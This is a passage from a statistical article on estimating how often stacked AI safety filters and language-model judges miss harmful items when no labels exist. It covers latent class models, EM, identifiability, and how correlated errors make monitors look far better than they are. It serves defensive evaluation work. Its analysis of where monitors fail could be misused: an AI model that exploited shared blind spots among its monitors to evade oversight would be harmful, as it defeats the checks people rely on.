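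Positive dependence makes the estimated total too low, so some researchers treat the estimate as a lower bound. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies the method to two automated text classifiers, one keyword-based and one meaning-based. The classifiers flagged 49 and 56 of 2,000 prediction markets, with 30 flagged by both, which gives an estimated total of about 91. The paper uses this figure only to diagnose how the classifiers fail, because dependence between them would bias it downward. A lower bound on the number of misses is of limited use for a safety filter because it can show that the system is bad but can't show that it is good.

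### A model with a hidden label

A latent class model needs no reviewer labels, whereas capture–recapture needs reviewers to remove the false alarms from the flagged items. The model treats each item's true label as unobserved and uses every filter's verdict on every item, harmful or not. These verdicts have to come from running the filters in parallel or from silent scoring, because serial logs omit some of them.

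Let p be the prevalence, mᵢ the miss rate of filter i, and fᵢ its false alarm rate. An item that filters 1 and 2 flag and filter 3 passes is either harmful or harmless, so the probability of this pattern has two terms:

p(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)m₃ + (1 − p)f₁f₂(1 − f₃)

Conditional independence allows the multiplication within each term. Every other pattern has a similar formula, in which a filter that flags contributes the factors 1 − mᵢ and fᵢ, and one that passes contributes mᵢ and 1 − fᵢ.

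The likelihood is the probability of the whole set of verdicts, given particular values of p and the error rates. If n(x) items have pattern x, its logarithm is

log L = Σ n(x) log P(x)

The sum runs over all the patterns, and the estimates are the values that make it as large as possible.

The table shows 10,000 items that three filters have judged, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filters miss 20%, 30% and 40% of the harmful items, and each wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Their errors are independent within the harmful items and within the harmless items. The developer sees every column except the last.

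| Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Items | Harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | Flags | 345 | 336 |
| Flags | Flags | Passes | 305 | 224 |
| Flags | Passes | Flags | 225 | 144 |
| Passes | Flags | Flags | 165 | 84 |
| Flags | Passes | Passes | 825 | 96 |
| Passes | Flags | Passes | 785 | 56 |
| Passes | Passes | Flags | 765 | 36 |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | 6,585 | 24 |

### The solution for three filters

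With three filters, ordinary algebra is enough to recover the error rates. Let dᵢ = 1 − mᵢ − fᵢ, which medical statisticians call Youden's index. It is the difference between the filter's flag rate on harmful items and its flag rate on harmless ones. Within each group the verdicts are unrelated, so across all items two filters can agree more than chance would predict only because both respond to harm. The variance of a yes-or-no label with prevalence p is p(1 − p), and the covariance between the two verdicts is therefore

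cov(i, j) = p(1 − p)dᵢdⱼ

The left side can be calculated from the counts. Filter 1 flags 17% of items, filter 2 flags 16%, and both flag the same 650 items, or 6.5%. Their covariance is 0.065 − 0.17 × 0.16 = 0.0378. The same calculation gives 0.0315 for filters 1 and 3, and 0.0270 for filters 2 and 3.

Multiplying the two covariances that involve filter 1 and dividing by the third cancels d₂ and d₃:

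cov(1, 2) × cov(1, 3)/cov(2, 3) = p(1 − p)d₁²

This comes to 0.0441, whose square root is 0.21. The corresponding roots for filters 2 and 3 are 0.18 and 0.15. Each root is dᵢ√(p(1 − p)), so the developer now knows how the filters compare but not how good any of them is. If the prevalence were known from another source, as it sometimes is in epidemiology, the rest of the calculation would be simple.

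Otherwise, the prevalence has to come from all three filters together. Write qᵢ for the share of items that filter i flags, and q₁₂ or q₁₂₃ for the share that two or three filters all flag. The three-way version of the covariance is

T = q₁₂₃ − q₁₂q₃ − q₁₃q₂ − q₂₃q₁ + 2q₁q₂q₃

and under the model it equals p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)d₁d₂d₃. Here T is 0.01512. Dividing it by the product of the three roots, 0.21 × 0.18 × 0.15, leaves a quantity that depends only on p:

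V = (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)) = 2.667

When harmful items are the minority, the solution is p = ½ − √(¼ − 1/(4 + V²)), which gives a prevalence of 10%. Then √(p(1 − p)) is 0.3, and dividing the three roots by it gives d₁ = 0.7, d₂ = 0.6 and d₃ = 0.5. The miss rates follow from

mᵢ = 1 − qᵢ − (1 − p)dᵢ

For filter 1 this is 1 − 0.17 − 0.63, or 20%. For the other two filters it is 30% and 40%. The false alarm rate, qᵢ − pdᵢ, is 10% for all three, so the method has recovered every rate without using labels.

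*The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) gives an equivalent solution and explains the choice of sign for the square roots. The counts fit equally well if the labels "harmful" and "harmless" are swapped, which would make the prevalence 90%. Analysts rule this out by assuming that each filter flags harmful items more often than harmless ones. This assumption is weak enough that a small language model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) met it despite accepting 78.6% of wrong answers, because it accepted right answers slightly more often.

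With more than three filters, there are more covariances than the solution needs. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, fit all the pairs and triples at once. They prove that, if the independence assumptions hold, the error in the estimates shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items, which is useful for a company with millions of unlabelled exchanges.

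### Expectation-maximisation

Most analysts maximise the likelihood numerically instead, usually with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from a guess at the true labels and alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current labels as true and calculate the prevalence and each filter's error rates from them (the M-step).
2. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to calculate each item's probability of being harmful, given its verdicts (the E-step). These probabilities become the new labels, so an item can count as 75% harmful and 25% harmless.

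The algorithm stops when the figures no longer change.

A common starting point is to treat an item as harmful if most of the filters flag it. In the table, 1,040 items have at least two flags. Filter 1 passed 165 of these, so its initial estimated miss rate is 15.9%. The initial estimates for the other two filters are 21.6% and 29.3%. All three estimates are too low because a majority vote counts harmful items as harmless when most of the filters missed them.

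The first E-step begins to correct this. For an item that filters 1 and 2 flag and filter 3 passes, the harmful term of the pattern's probability is 0.0201 and the harmless term is 0.0066. The item's probability of being harmful is therefore 0.0201/(0.0201 + 0.0066), or 75%, instead of the 100% the vote implied. For an item that only filter 1 flags, the probability rises from 0% to about 7%. Recalculating the error rates with these partial labels gives miss rates of 18.8%, 26.2% and 35.7%, and further rounds bring them to 20%, 30% and 40%.

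*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced this use of the algorithm and described it as "slow but sure". Jaffe and colleagues point out, however, that EM is guaranteed to reach only a local maximum of the likelihood, and they suggest starting it from their own solution.

Versions of the algorithm that work well for labelling can be poor at estimating miss rates. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) rounds each item's probability to 0 or 1 after every E-step. It ran up to about eight times as fast as the original algorithm and chose labels about as accurately. In the three-filter example, though, rounding after the first E-step would restore the majority vote exactly, so the algorithm would stop with all three miss rates too low.

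The pseudocode in *SkillAggregation* (2024), a paper on combining the verdicts of language-model judges, leaves the prevalence out of the E-step, which amounts to assuming that half of all items are harmful. Even with the correct error rates, it would give an item that only filter 1 flags a 54% chance of being harmful, when the true figure is 12% (96 in 825). Anyone who takes such code from a setting with balanced classes needs to restore the prevalence before using the code on traffic where harm is rare.

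### Three radiologists

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, fit the model to real verdicts. Three experienced readers looked for thickening of the membrane around the lungs in chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. All three saw it in 34 men, and none saw it in 1,513.

The estimated prevalence is 5.4%, or about 91 men, and the estimated miss rates are 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%. As in the three-filter example, treating the majority opinion as the truth gives lower miss rates, here 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%. Multiplying the model's three miss rates gives 2.1%, so all three readers would have missed about two affected men.

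These estimates are very imprecise, with a standard error of 11 percentage points for the first reader's miss rate, because the data contain so few affected men. A developer could reduce this kind of uncertainty by scoring more traffic, but correlated errors are harder to fix. The second reader appears to be the least accurate, though Walter and Irwig note that the results are also consistent with correlated errors between the other two, which would make those two look better than they are and the second reader look worse. A language-model judge that disagrees with two similar judges could get a bad score for the same reason.

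### Two filters in two populations

A developer with only two filters can't solve the model from one set of traffic without further assumptions. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solve it by applying both tests in two populations with different prevalences. They assume that the tests' errors are conditionally independent and that each test has the same error rates in both populations. The two sets of counts are then just enough to determine the four error rates and the two prevalences.

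Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One population is 555 people from a school district in the southern United States, and the other is 1,322 people from a study at a sanatorium in Missouri. The estimated prevalence is 2.7% in the school district group and 71.7% in the sanatorium group.

| | Mantoux test | Tine test |
|---|---|---|
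| Estimated miss rate | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Miss rate among 362 patients with a positive culture | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Estimated false alarm rate | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The second row is an independent check, from patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria in a laboratory. The agreement is good, and a developer would like to have this kind of evidence for a filter.

But it supports the separate miss rates much more strongly than the joint one. Multiplying the estimated miss rates gives about 0.1% as the share of cases that both tests miss. If the true share were 1%, ten times as large, the true separate miss rates would be only about one percentage point higher than the estimates, and a check on 362 patients can't reliably detect a difference that small. There is also some reason to expect the tests' errors to overlap. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests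 with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both tests in their example measure a skin reaction on the arm.

For AI filters, the two populations could be ordinary traffic and traffic from accounts already under investigation. The prevalences would certainly differ. Equal miss rates are less plausible, because people who try hard to get harmful answers probably word their requests differently from people who ask once out of curiosity.

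### Many raters and more than two verdicts

Dawid and Skene's model extends the yes-or-no version to allow more than two categories. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and one of the five rated every patient three times. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each rating for each true state, instead of a miss rate and a false alarm rate. The EM algorithm works as before, but it estimates a row of the matrix in place of each error rate.

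This model would suit filters like Yang's judges, which can ask for human review as well as allow or block an action. It can estimate how often a judge returns "review" on harmful actions without first deciding whether that counts as a catch. But it requires estimating many more quantities. The anaesthetists' example has 60 error probabilities, and Walter and Irwig warn that such estimates are likely to be unstable except in very large samples. Dawid and Skene tested the stability of their estimates by removing raters and patients and refitting the model, which is easy to do with filters too.

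Researchers now use the method on language models. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits it to judges' yes-or-no verdicts and uses agreement with the majority vote to decide which class is which. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it to combine the labels of two language-model classifiers. It starts the algorithm from 400 human labels and builds in a preference for accurate classifiers, because the verdicts of only two raters don't determine the answer. Both papers assume the models' errors are independent, although Yang found strong correlations between judges.

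### From the filters' miss rates to the system's

We can calculate the end-to-end miss rate from the model's estimate of each filter's miss rate. Under conditional independence, a veto stack misses m₁m₂…m_k of the harmful items, and an escalation cascade misses 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)…(1 − m_k). For the three filters in the table, the veto stack misses 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 2.4%, and the cascade misses 66.4%.

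The E-step can't independently check the veto stack's miss rate. It gives each item that all three filters passed a 0.36% chance of being harmful, which implies that about 24 of those 6,585 items are harmful, or 2.4% of the 1,000 harmful ones. This matches the veto stack's figure because the 0.36% is itself calculated using the product of the three miss rates. The verdicts don't directly show how many of the items that every filter passed are harmful. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that without conditional independence, Dawid and Skene's way of reaching a single answer is unavailable.

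The independence assumption is therefore used twice, first to estimate each filter's miss rate and then to combine the estimates. Filters A and B each catch 800 of the 1,000 harmful items, but capture–recapture estimates the total at 865, so each filter appears to catch 92.5% of harmful items and miss 7.5%.

| | Each filter's miss rate | Veto stack | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence assumed in both steps | 7.5% | 0.56% | 14% |
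| True miss rates, combined as if independent | 20% | 4% | 36% |
| Actual figures | 20% | 14% | 26% |

For the veto stack, combining the filters' true miss rates as if their misses were independent gives a figure 3.5 times too low, and estimating those rates under the same assumption lowers it by another factor of seven. For the cascade, the two errors partly cancel, but the result is still only a little over half the actual rate.

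## When does agreement between filters determine the miss rate?

In the example with three filters and 10,000 items, algebra recovered the true error rates because only one other set of rates fits the same counts, and it merely swaps the labels "harmful" and "harmless". Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would narrow it to one value under the model's assumptions. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) ask whether someone who knew exactly how often each pattern of verdicts occurs could work out the parameters. If that isn't possible, observing more traffic doesn't help. Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010) note in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies* that even an infinite sample is sometimes too small to estimate how common a disease is from a single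 imperfect test.

### Counting the unknowns

With k filters there are 2ᵏ patterns of verdicts. Their frequencies add up to 1, so the developer observes 2ᵏ − 1 free numbers. Under conditional independence, the 2k + 1 unknowns are the prevalence, k miss rates and k false alarm rates. If the filters' errors can depend on each other in any way, each pattern has one probability among harmful items and another among harmless ones. There are then 2(2ᵏ − 1) + 1 = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 unknowns.

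| Filters | Free frequencies | Unknowns under conditional independence | Unknowns with unrestricted dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 31 |

Two filters are too few to determine the miss rate, even under conditional independence. In the three-filter example, filters 1 and 2 alone provide three frequencies: how often each flags an item and how often both do. The true rates are a prevalence of 10%, miss rates of 20% and 30%, and false alarm rates of 10%. A prevalence of 20%, miss rates of 41% and 48%, and false alarm rates of 6.5% and 7% would produce the same three frequencies. As a veto stack, the two filters miss 6% of harmful items in the first case and about 20% in the second. Capture–recapture works with two filters only because reviewers remove the false alarms first, which leaves three unknowns for three frequencies.

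With unrestricted dependence, the unknowns always outnumber the data by more than two to one, so adding filters doesn't help. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* shows that the prevalence could then be anything from 0 to 100%. If harmful and harmless items both produce exactly the pattern frequencies that the developer observed, any mixture of the two fits the data. Requiring harmful items to get at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't exclude this case, because both kinds get equally many. Therefore, if a method always reports an interval, and the interval contains the true prevalence 95% of the time whatever the dependence, it must report the whole range at least 90% of the time, at any sample size.

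Hui and Walter's design adds a second population instead of a third filter. Each population contributes three frequencies but only one new unknown, its prevalence, so two filters in two populations give six frequencies for six unknowns. If the two prevalences are equal, both populations have the same expected frequencies, which leaves three frequencies for five unknowns.

*Prior Precision, Prior Accuracy, and the Estimation of Disease Prevalence* advises that modelling dependence between tests requires more tests or more populations. For two filters, more populations can't be enough, even when they provide as many frequencies as there are unknowns. Allowing dependence adds two unknowns, one correlation among harmful items and one among harmless items. Three populations then give nine frequencies for nine unknowns, and four give twelve for ten. But every population is a mixture of the same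 two lists of pattern frequencies, one for harmful items and one for harmless items. On a graph, the populations would all lie on the line segment between those two lists, and adding more points on the segment doesn't determine where its ends are.

### Why the right count is not enough

Goodman showed in 1974 that a model can be unidentifiable even when the data have at least as many degrees of freedom as the model has parameters. People who work with diagnostic tests commonly believe otherwise, according to *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing* (Jones, Johnson and colleagues, 2010). Goodman's counterexample, as Allman and colleagues describe it, has four yes-or-no measurements and three hidden classes, which makes 14 parameters for 15 free frequencies. The distributions that this model can produce have only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of parameter values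 lead to the same data.

A developer could easily run into this case, because three classes (harmless, harmful and easy, harmful and hard) are a natural way to represent items that are hard for every filter. With four filters, that model would pass the parameter count but still give an arbitrary answer. Bayesian software would hide the problem because it always returns an estimate. But *Partially-Latent Class Models (pLCM) for Case-Control Studies of Childhood Pneumonia Etiology* (2014) points out that the uncertainty about a non-identifiable parameter never shrinks to zero, however large the sample.

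The miss rate can also remain undetermined for a simpler reason, which is that one filter is uninformative. Suppose a developer has two good filters and adds a third that flags inputs by coin flip. There are now seven equations and seven unknowns, but the coin flips carry no information about harm, so the developer knows no more about the miss rate than before.

A theorem that Kruskal published in 1977 gives a condition that does guarantee a unique answer. For each filter, write down one row of verdict probabilities per class. Filter 1 in the example flags 80% of harmful items and passes 20%, so its harmful row is (0.8, 0.2), and its harmless row is (0.1, 0.9). The Kruskal rank of this table is the largest number I such that any I of its rows are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. With two classes, the rank is 2 if the rows differ and 1 if they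 are the same. For three conditionally independent filters and r classes, none of them empty, the parameters are unique up to relabelling if

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

With two classes, the ranks must add up to at least 6. Egami and Shin (2026), who study AI models as annotators, note in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that three informative yes-or-no labels reach exactly this minimum. Replacing one of them with a coin flip lowers the sum to 5, so the condition fails.

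Allman and colleagues extend the theorem to more filters by combining them into three groups and treating each group as a single filter. With three classes, the ranks of the three groups' tables must sum to at least 8. The table for one yes-or-no filter has a rank of at most 2, but two filters together have four possible verdicts, so their table can have a rank of 3. Four filters can therefore reach at most 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, while five can reach 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.

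Grouping also weakens the independence assumption. Egami and Shin allow any dependence within a group, as long as errors are independent across at least three groups. They suggest putting GPT models in one group, Claude models in another and an open-source model in a third. Yang's results give reason to doubt that grouping, since judges from different companies had clearly correlated misses.

### Swapped labels and other solutions

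Kruskal's condition still allows the solution with swapped labels. A model is locally identifiable if no slightly different parameter values would produce the same data, and globally identifiable if no other values would. The three-filter model is locally identifiable, but it becomes globally identifiable only when the developer rules out the swap. Egami and Shin do this by assuming that one chosen filter flags harmful items more often than harmless ones. They don't need to assume this of every filter, because swapping the labels reverses the comparison for all of them at once.

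A swap is easy to recognise, but a model may also have a finite number of solutions that aren't relabellings of each other. Allman and colleagues warn that counting dimensions can't rule this out. Running the EM algorithm from several starting guesses may reveal such solutions. Even specialists can get the conditions for identifiability wrong. *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (Ouyang and Xu, 2021) showed that a condition published in 2004 as guaranteeing local identifiability was necessary but not sufficient.

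Allman and colleagues' own results for several filters are generic, meaning they hold for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. Values drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of falling in that set, and Allman and colleagues consider this generally sufficient for data analysis. It is less reassuring for safety filters because, with three filters and two classes, the model fails if a filter is uninformative or a class is empty, and the harmful class is nearly empty in real traffic.

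### Rare harm and weak filters

A case close to an exception can be almost as bad as the exception itself. The three-filter solution divides the covariances between filters by one another, and a covariance shrinks as harm becomes rarer or either filter becomes less informative. If harm is very rare or one filter is barely informative, the developer is dividing one small, noisy number by another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) applies the equations behind this solution to panels of AI judges.

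In the example with 10,000 items and a prevalence of 10%, the covariance between filters 1 and 2 is 0.0378, about 20 times its standard error. If the same filters judge ten million items, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, the sample again contains 1,000 harmful items, but the covariance is 0.000042, only about 1.5 times its standard error. The noise comes from false alarms. The two filters flag about 560 of the same harmful items, but also about 100,000 of the same harmless ones by chance.

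With a false alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 10%, the filters would share only about ten false alarms, and the covariance would be 23 times its standard error. A developer could therefore get much better estimates by raising the filters' thresholds. But this would also change the miss rates, so the estimates would describe the filters at thresholds the developer doesn't use.

A weak filter causes a similar problem at any prevalence. If filter 3 flagged 12% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, its covariance with filter 1 in the original 10,000 items would be about 0.0013, with a standard error of 0.0012. Adding a poor third filter just to reach the required number makes the model identifiable in theory but not in practice. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* finds that the difference between a judge's two flag rates determines how well the model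 recovers the true labels.

Even a well-behaved model can need a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* simulates a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test using Hui and Walter's design. It finds that estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within roughly five percentage points takes about 50,000 samples. If the investigators knew which animals were infected, about 320 infected animals would be enough. *Latent Class Analysis*, a simulation study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that estimates of sensitivity and prevalence can be severely biased when there are few tests, a couple of hundred observations and a model simpler than reality. This bias is most concerning when the disease is rare.

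### Two worlds with identical verdicts

All of these conditions assume conditional independence. Without it, two very different miss rates can produce exactly the same verdicts.

Suppose that three filters judge a million items and never raise a false alarm. In world one, 10% of the items are harmful, and none of the filters can detect 15% of those, perhaps because nobody had thought of that kind of harm when the filters were built. Each filter independently catches each of the other harmful items with probability 0.94. In world two, 8.5% of the items are harmful, and each filter independently catches each of them with probability 0.94.

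| Verdicts | Items in either world | Harmful in world one | Harmful in world two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three flag | 70,600 | 70,600 | 70,600 |
| Two flag | 13,519 | 13,519 | 13,519 |
| One flags | 863 | 863 | 863 |
| None flags | 915,018 | 15,018 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 85,000 |

The developer sees only the first two columns, so the 15,000 invisible items in world one look exactly like harmless ones. As a veto stack, the three filters miss 15% of harmful items in world one and 0.02% in world two, a factor of about 700. As a cascade, they miss 29% in world one and 17% in world two.

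Conditional independence holds in world two but fails in world one, where the correlation (phi) between any two filters' misses is 0.70. Fitting a latent class model that assumes independence would give an estimated prevalence of 8.5% and an estimated miss rate of 6% per filter in both worlds, although each filter's true miss rate in world one is 20%. More traffic would only narrow the interval around 6%.

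A goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether the fitted model reproduces the observed frequencies, can't distinguish the two worlds either, because the model fits both perfectly. With three filters there is nothing to test, since the model's seven unknowns can usually match the seven frequencies. With four or more filters (k of them), Egami and Shin propose using the 2ᵏ − 2k − 2 spare frequencies, six for four filters, to test the independence assumption. Failing the test would be evidence against independence, but they caution that passing it doesn't establish independence. Adding filters wouldn't distinguish the two worlds if the new filters also couldn't detect the invisible items, and adding a second population wouldn't help if the same share of its harmful items were invisible.

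The same thing happens with filters that raise false alarms, if they flag invisible items at the same rate as harmless ones. Let s be the invisible share of harmful items, V(x) the probability of pattern x for a visible harmful item, and H(x) its probability for a harmless item. The frequency of the pattern is then

P(x) = p(1 − s)V(x) + (1 − p(1 − s))H(x)

The prevalence p and the invisible share s appear only in the product p(1 − s), the share of items that are both harmful and visible, which is 8.5% in both worlds. The verdicts can determine this product, but s could still be anything from zero to 91.5%. At 91.5%, every item that the model treats as harmless is harmful. Allman and colleagues mention this exception, where two classes have the same verdict probabilities and the data determine only their combined size. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, the veto stack misses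 14.6% of harmful items in world one, slightly less than before because it flags a few invisible items by chance.

Human labels could distinguish the two worlds. In the original example, 1.6% of the items that no filter flags are harmful in world one, so a random sample of 200 of them would include at least one harmful item 96% of the time. In world two, this would happen less than 1% of the time. So few labels are enough only because harm is common in the example. If the prevalence of harm in world one were one in 10,000, the same test would take about 220,000 labels.

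### Items that are hard but not invisible

Wildlife statisticians have the same problem with animals that no trap can catch. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, reports that they usually dismiss it by saying they are estimating only the observable part of the population. Developers of safety filters can't use that defence, because the miss rate is the share of harmful items that no filter catches.

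The problem persists even if every animal can be caught. Link warned in 2003 that reasonable models can predict nearly identical data from populations of very different sizes. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini responded in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (2006) that population size is identifiable if the analyst assumes the animals' chances of capture follow a particular family of distributions. In a reply published with their paper, Link agreed but called this "not very reassuring", because the analyst can't tell from the data which family is right.

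Link's main example applies directly to four calls to the same AI judge, with no false alarms. In one model, three quarters of harmful items have a 25% chance of being flagged on each call and the rest have a 75% chance. In the other, the chances follow a beta distribution, the family used earlier to check Han's formula against Yang's counts. Under both models, the expected numbers of items flagged by exactly one, two, three and four calls are in the ratio 28:18:12:7. Yet all four calls miss 24% of harmful items in the first model and 49% in the second. Assuming a minimum chance of detection doesn't solve the problem. In another of Link's examples, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught over six rounds of trapping, and the same data still fit either 13% or 18% of animals never being caught.

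Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, separate the assumptions that data can contradict from the one that links the observed cases to the unobserved ones, which no data of this kind can test. They analyse a popular alternative to independence that lets every pair of filters be dependent but excludes an interaction among all of them. For three filters with no false alarms, it estimates the number of harmful items that all three miss as

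n₀₀₀ = n₁₁₁n₁₀₀n₀₁₀n₀₀₁/(n₁₁₀n₁₀₁n₀₁₁)

where 1 means that a filter flagged the item and 0 that it didn't. Applied to the table, the formula gives 18 in both worlds. The model is more flexible than independence, but it is just as wrong about world one.

Ameur and colleagues similarly conclude that the size of the dependence between three AI judges can't be estimated from their verdicts alone, so any limit on it has to come from another source, such as human labels. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend publishing no estimate if nobody can justify the untestable assumption for the data in question.

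## How wrong are the estimates when independence is falsely assumed?

Assuming independence usually makes filters look better than they are. A latent class model that assumes conditional independence attributes all agreement beyond chance between two filters to both responding to harm. If they agree partly because the same items fool both, the model treats that agreement as evidence of accuracy.

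### One correlated pair

Suppose filters 1 and 2 tend to miss the same harmful items, while filter 3's errors are unrelated to theirs. Let c be the covariance of the first two filters' misses among harmful items, J − m₁m₂. Their covariance across all items is then

cov(1, 2) = p(1 − p)d₁d₂ + pc

The other two covariances don't change. Compared with its value under independence, cov(1, 2) is too large by a factor of

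K = 1 + c/((1 − p)d₁d₂)

In the three-filter solution, cov(1, 2) is in the numerator for filters 1 and 2 but in the denominator for filter 3. The roots for filters 1 and 2 are therefore too large by a factor of √K, and the root for filter 3 is too small by the same factor. Subtil and colleagues derive equivalent formulas and show that negative dependence has the opposite effect.

Take the earlier example with 10,000 items, but let filters 1 and 2 both miss 14% of the harmful items instead of the 6% that independence would give. Phi is then 0.44, about the median that Yang found between language-model judges. The covariance rises from 0.0378 to 0.0458, so K is 1.21. The three-way term T rises from 0.01512 to 0.01872, which makes V about 3.0 and lowers the estimated prevalence. The rest of the solution gives these figures:

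| | True | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 8.4% |
| Filter 1's miss rate | 20% | 6.7% |
| Filter 2's miss rate | 30% | 18.6% |
| Filter 3's miss rate | 40% | 40% |
| Filter 3's false alarm rate | 10% | 10.9% |
| Veto stack's miss rate | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Cascade's miss rate | 61.6% | 54.4% |

The veto stack's estimated miss rate is eleven times too low, although the model reproduces all eight verdict counts exactly.

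Filter 3 looks worse only in its false alarm rate. The model in effect counts about 160 harmful items as harmless, mostly ones that filters 1 and 2 both missed. Filter 3 missed 40% of these, the same share as for all harmful items, so its estimated miss rate stays correct. But it flagged the other 60%, and the model counts those catches as false alarms.

### Shared false alarms

Suppose instead that filters 1 and 2 have independent misses but their false alarms have a phi of 0.3, as Yang found for the rule layer and the DeepSeek judge. The model then estimates both filters' miss rates correctly but understates their false alarm rates. It estimates filter 3's miss rate at 58% instead of 40%, the prevalence at 15% instead of 10%, and the veto stack's miss rate at 3.5% instead of 2.4%.

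A smaller phi has a larger effect on the covariance here because harmless items are nine times as common as harmful ones. Subtil and colleagues also find that dependence matters more in the larger class. In real traffic the imbalance is far greater. If one item in 10,000 is harmful and the first two filters each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless items, a phi of 0.1 between their false alarms adds about 0.0001 to their covariance, while the filters' response to actual harm adds about 0.000056.

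In *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, Torrance (1994) found the same pattern by simulating three or four raters, some of whom had positively correlated errors. The model usually understated the correlated raters' error rates and overstated the independent raters' error rates. It also tended to overstate prevalence when the true prevalence was below 50%. Torrance considered the method most dangerous when prevalence is low and false positives are common, as is the case for many safety filters.

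Torrance reports that Vacek, who studied Hui and Walter's design in 1985, showed that correlated errors can lead to understated error rates and can bias the estimated prevalence in either direction. In the three-filter algebra, shared misses lower the estimated prevalence and shared false alarms raise it, which suggests why the bias can go either way.

### Dependence among all the filters

When the same items are hard for every filter, there is no independent filter to look worse than the others. Suppose three filters each miss 55% of the hardest tenth of harmful items and 5% of the rest, as in the example of Eckhardt and Lee's model. Suppose also that 10% of traffic is harmful and that the filters never flag a harmless item.

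Each filter truly misses 10% of harmful items, but the three-filter solution gives 6.2%. It also puts the prevalence at 9.5%, because it classifies some of the hard items as harmless. The three filters all miss 1.7% of harmful items, while the model's estimate is 0.024%, about 70 times too low. Using the correct separate miss rates and multiplying them would give 0.1%, so the estimation step has made a bad answer about four times worse. (In the two worlds with identical verdicts, where some harmful items were invisible to every filter, the factor was about 700.)

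If all the filters also share false alarms, the estimated prevalence can be too high while every estimated miss rate is still too low. Pepe and Janes (2005) give a real example in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*. They fitted the model to three hearing tests on 666 people whose true hearing status was known from a reference measurement, so they could check the estimates.

| | Estimated by the model | Measured against the reference |
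|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of hearing impairment | 54% | 42% |
| Miss rates of the three tests | 16%, 24%, 10% | 34%, 38%, 25% |
| False alarm rates of the three tests | 13%, 13%, 31% | 40%, 36%, 54% |
| Share of impaired people that all three miss | 0.4% | 13.7% |

Of the 162 people who tested negative three times, 38 had impaired hearing, but the model implies only one or two. A developer who used this model for a veto stack of three such filters would have understated the stack's miss rate by a factor of about 35.

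These were poor tests, and good filters would leave less room for such large errors in the separate rates. But an analyst without the reference measurement could not have detected the errors from the eight verdict counts. Pepe and Janes conclude by cautioning strongly against using latent class analysis with only three tests. In the published version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they instead ask analysts to justify their assumptions about dependence carefully, but they still say that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

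### A simulation with five tests

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) measured how much a wrong assumption about dependence matters in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. Their simulation was based on tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Each simulated dataset had 500 people, half of them infected. Four similar blood tests could have correlated errors, and a fifth test, which tries to grow the bacteria in a culture, had errors independent of theirs. Every test had a median sensitivity of 65%. The median specificity was 90% for the blood tests and 99% for the culture.

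Keddie and colleagues created dependence by giving each person a random value that raised or lowered the accuracy of all four blood tests together. They did this for infected people, uninfected people, both or neither, and generated 1,000 datasets for each case. They fitted five models to every dataset, including one that assumed independence and one that treated the culture as perfectly accurate.

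The independence model's sensitivity estimates had little bias on average in any of the four cases. Its 95% intervals were less reliable, and the table shows how often they contained the true value when the dependence was only among infected people.

| | Independence assumed | Culture assumed perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests' sensitivity | 80% | 89% |
| Blood tests' specificity | 95% | 0% |
| Culture's sensitivity | 95% | 0% |
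| Culture's specificity | 8% | 0% |

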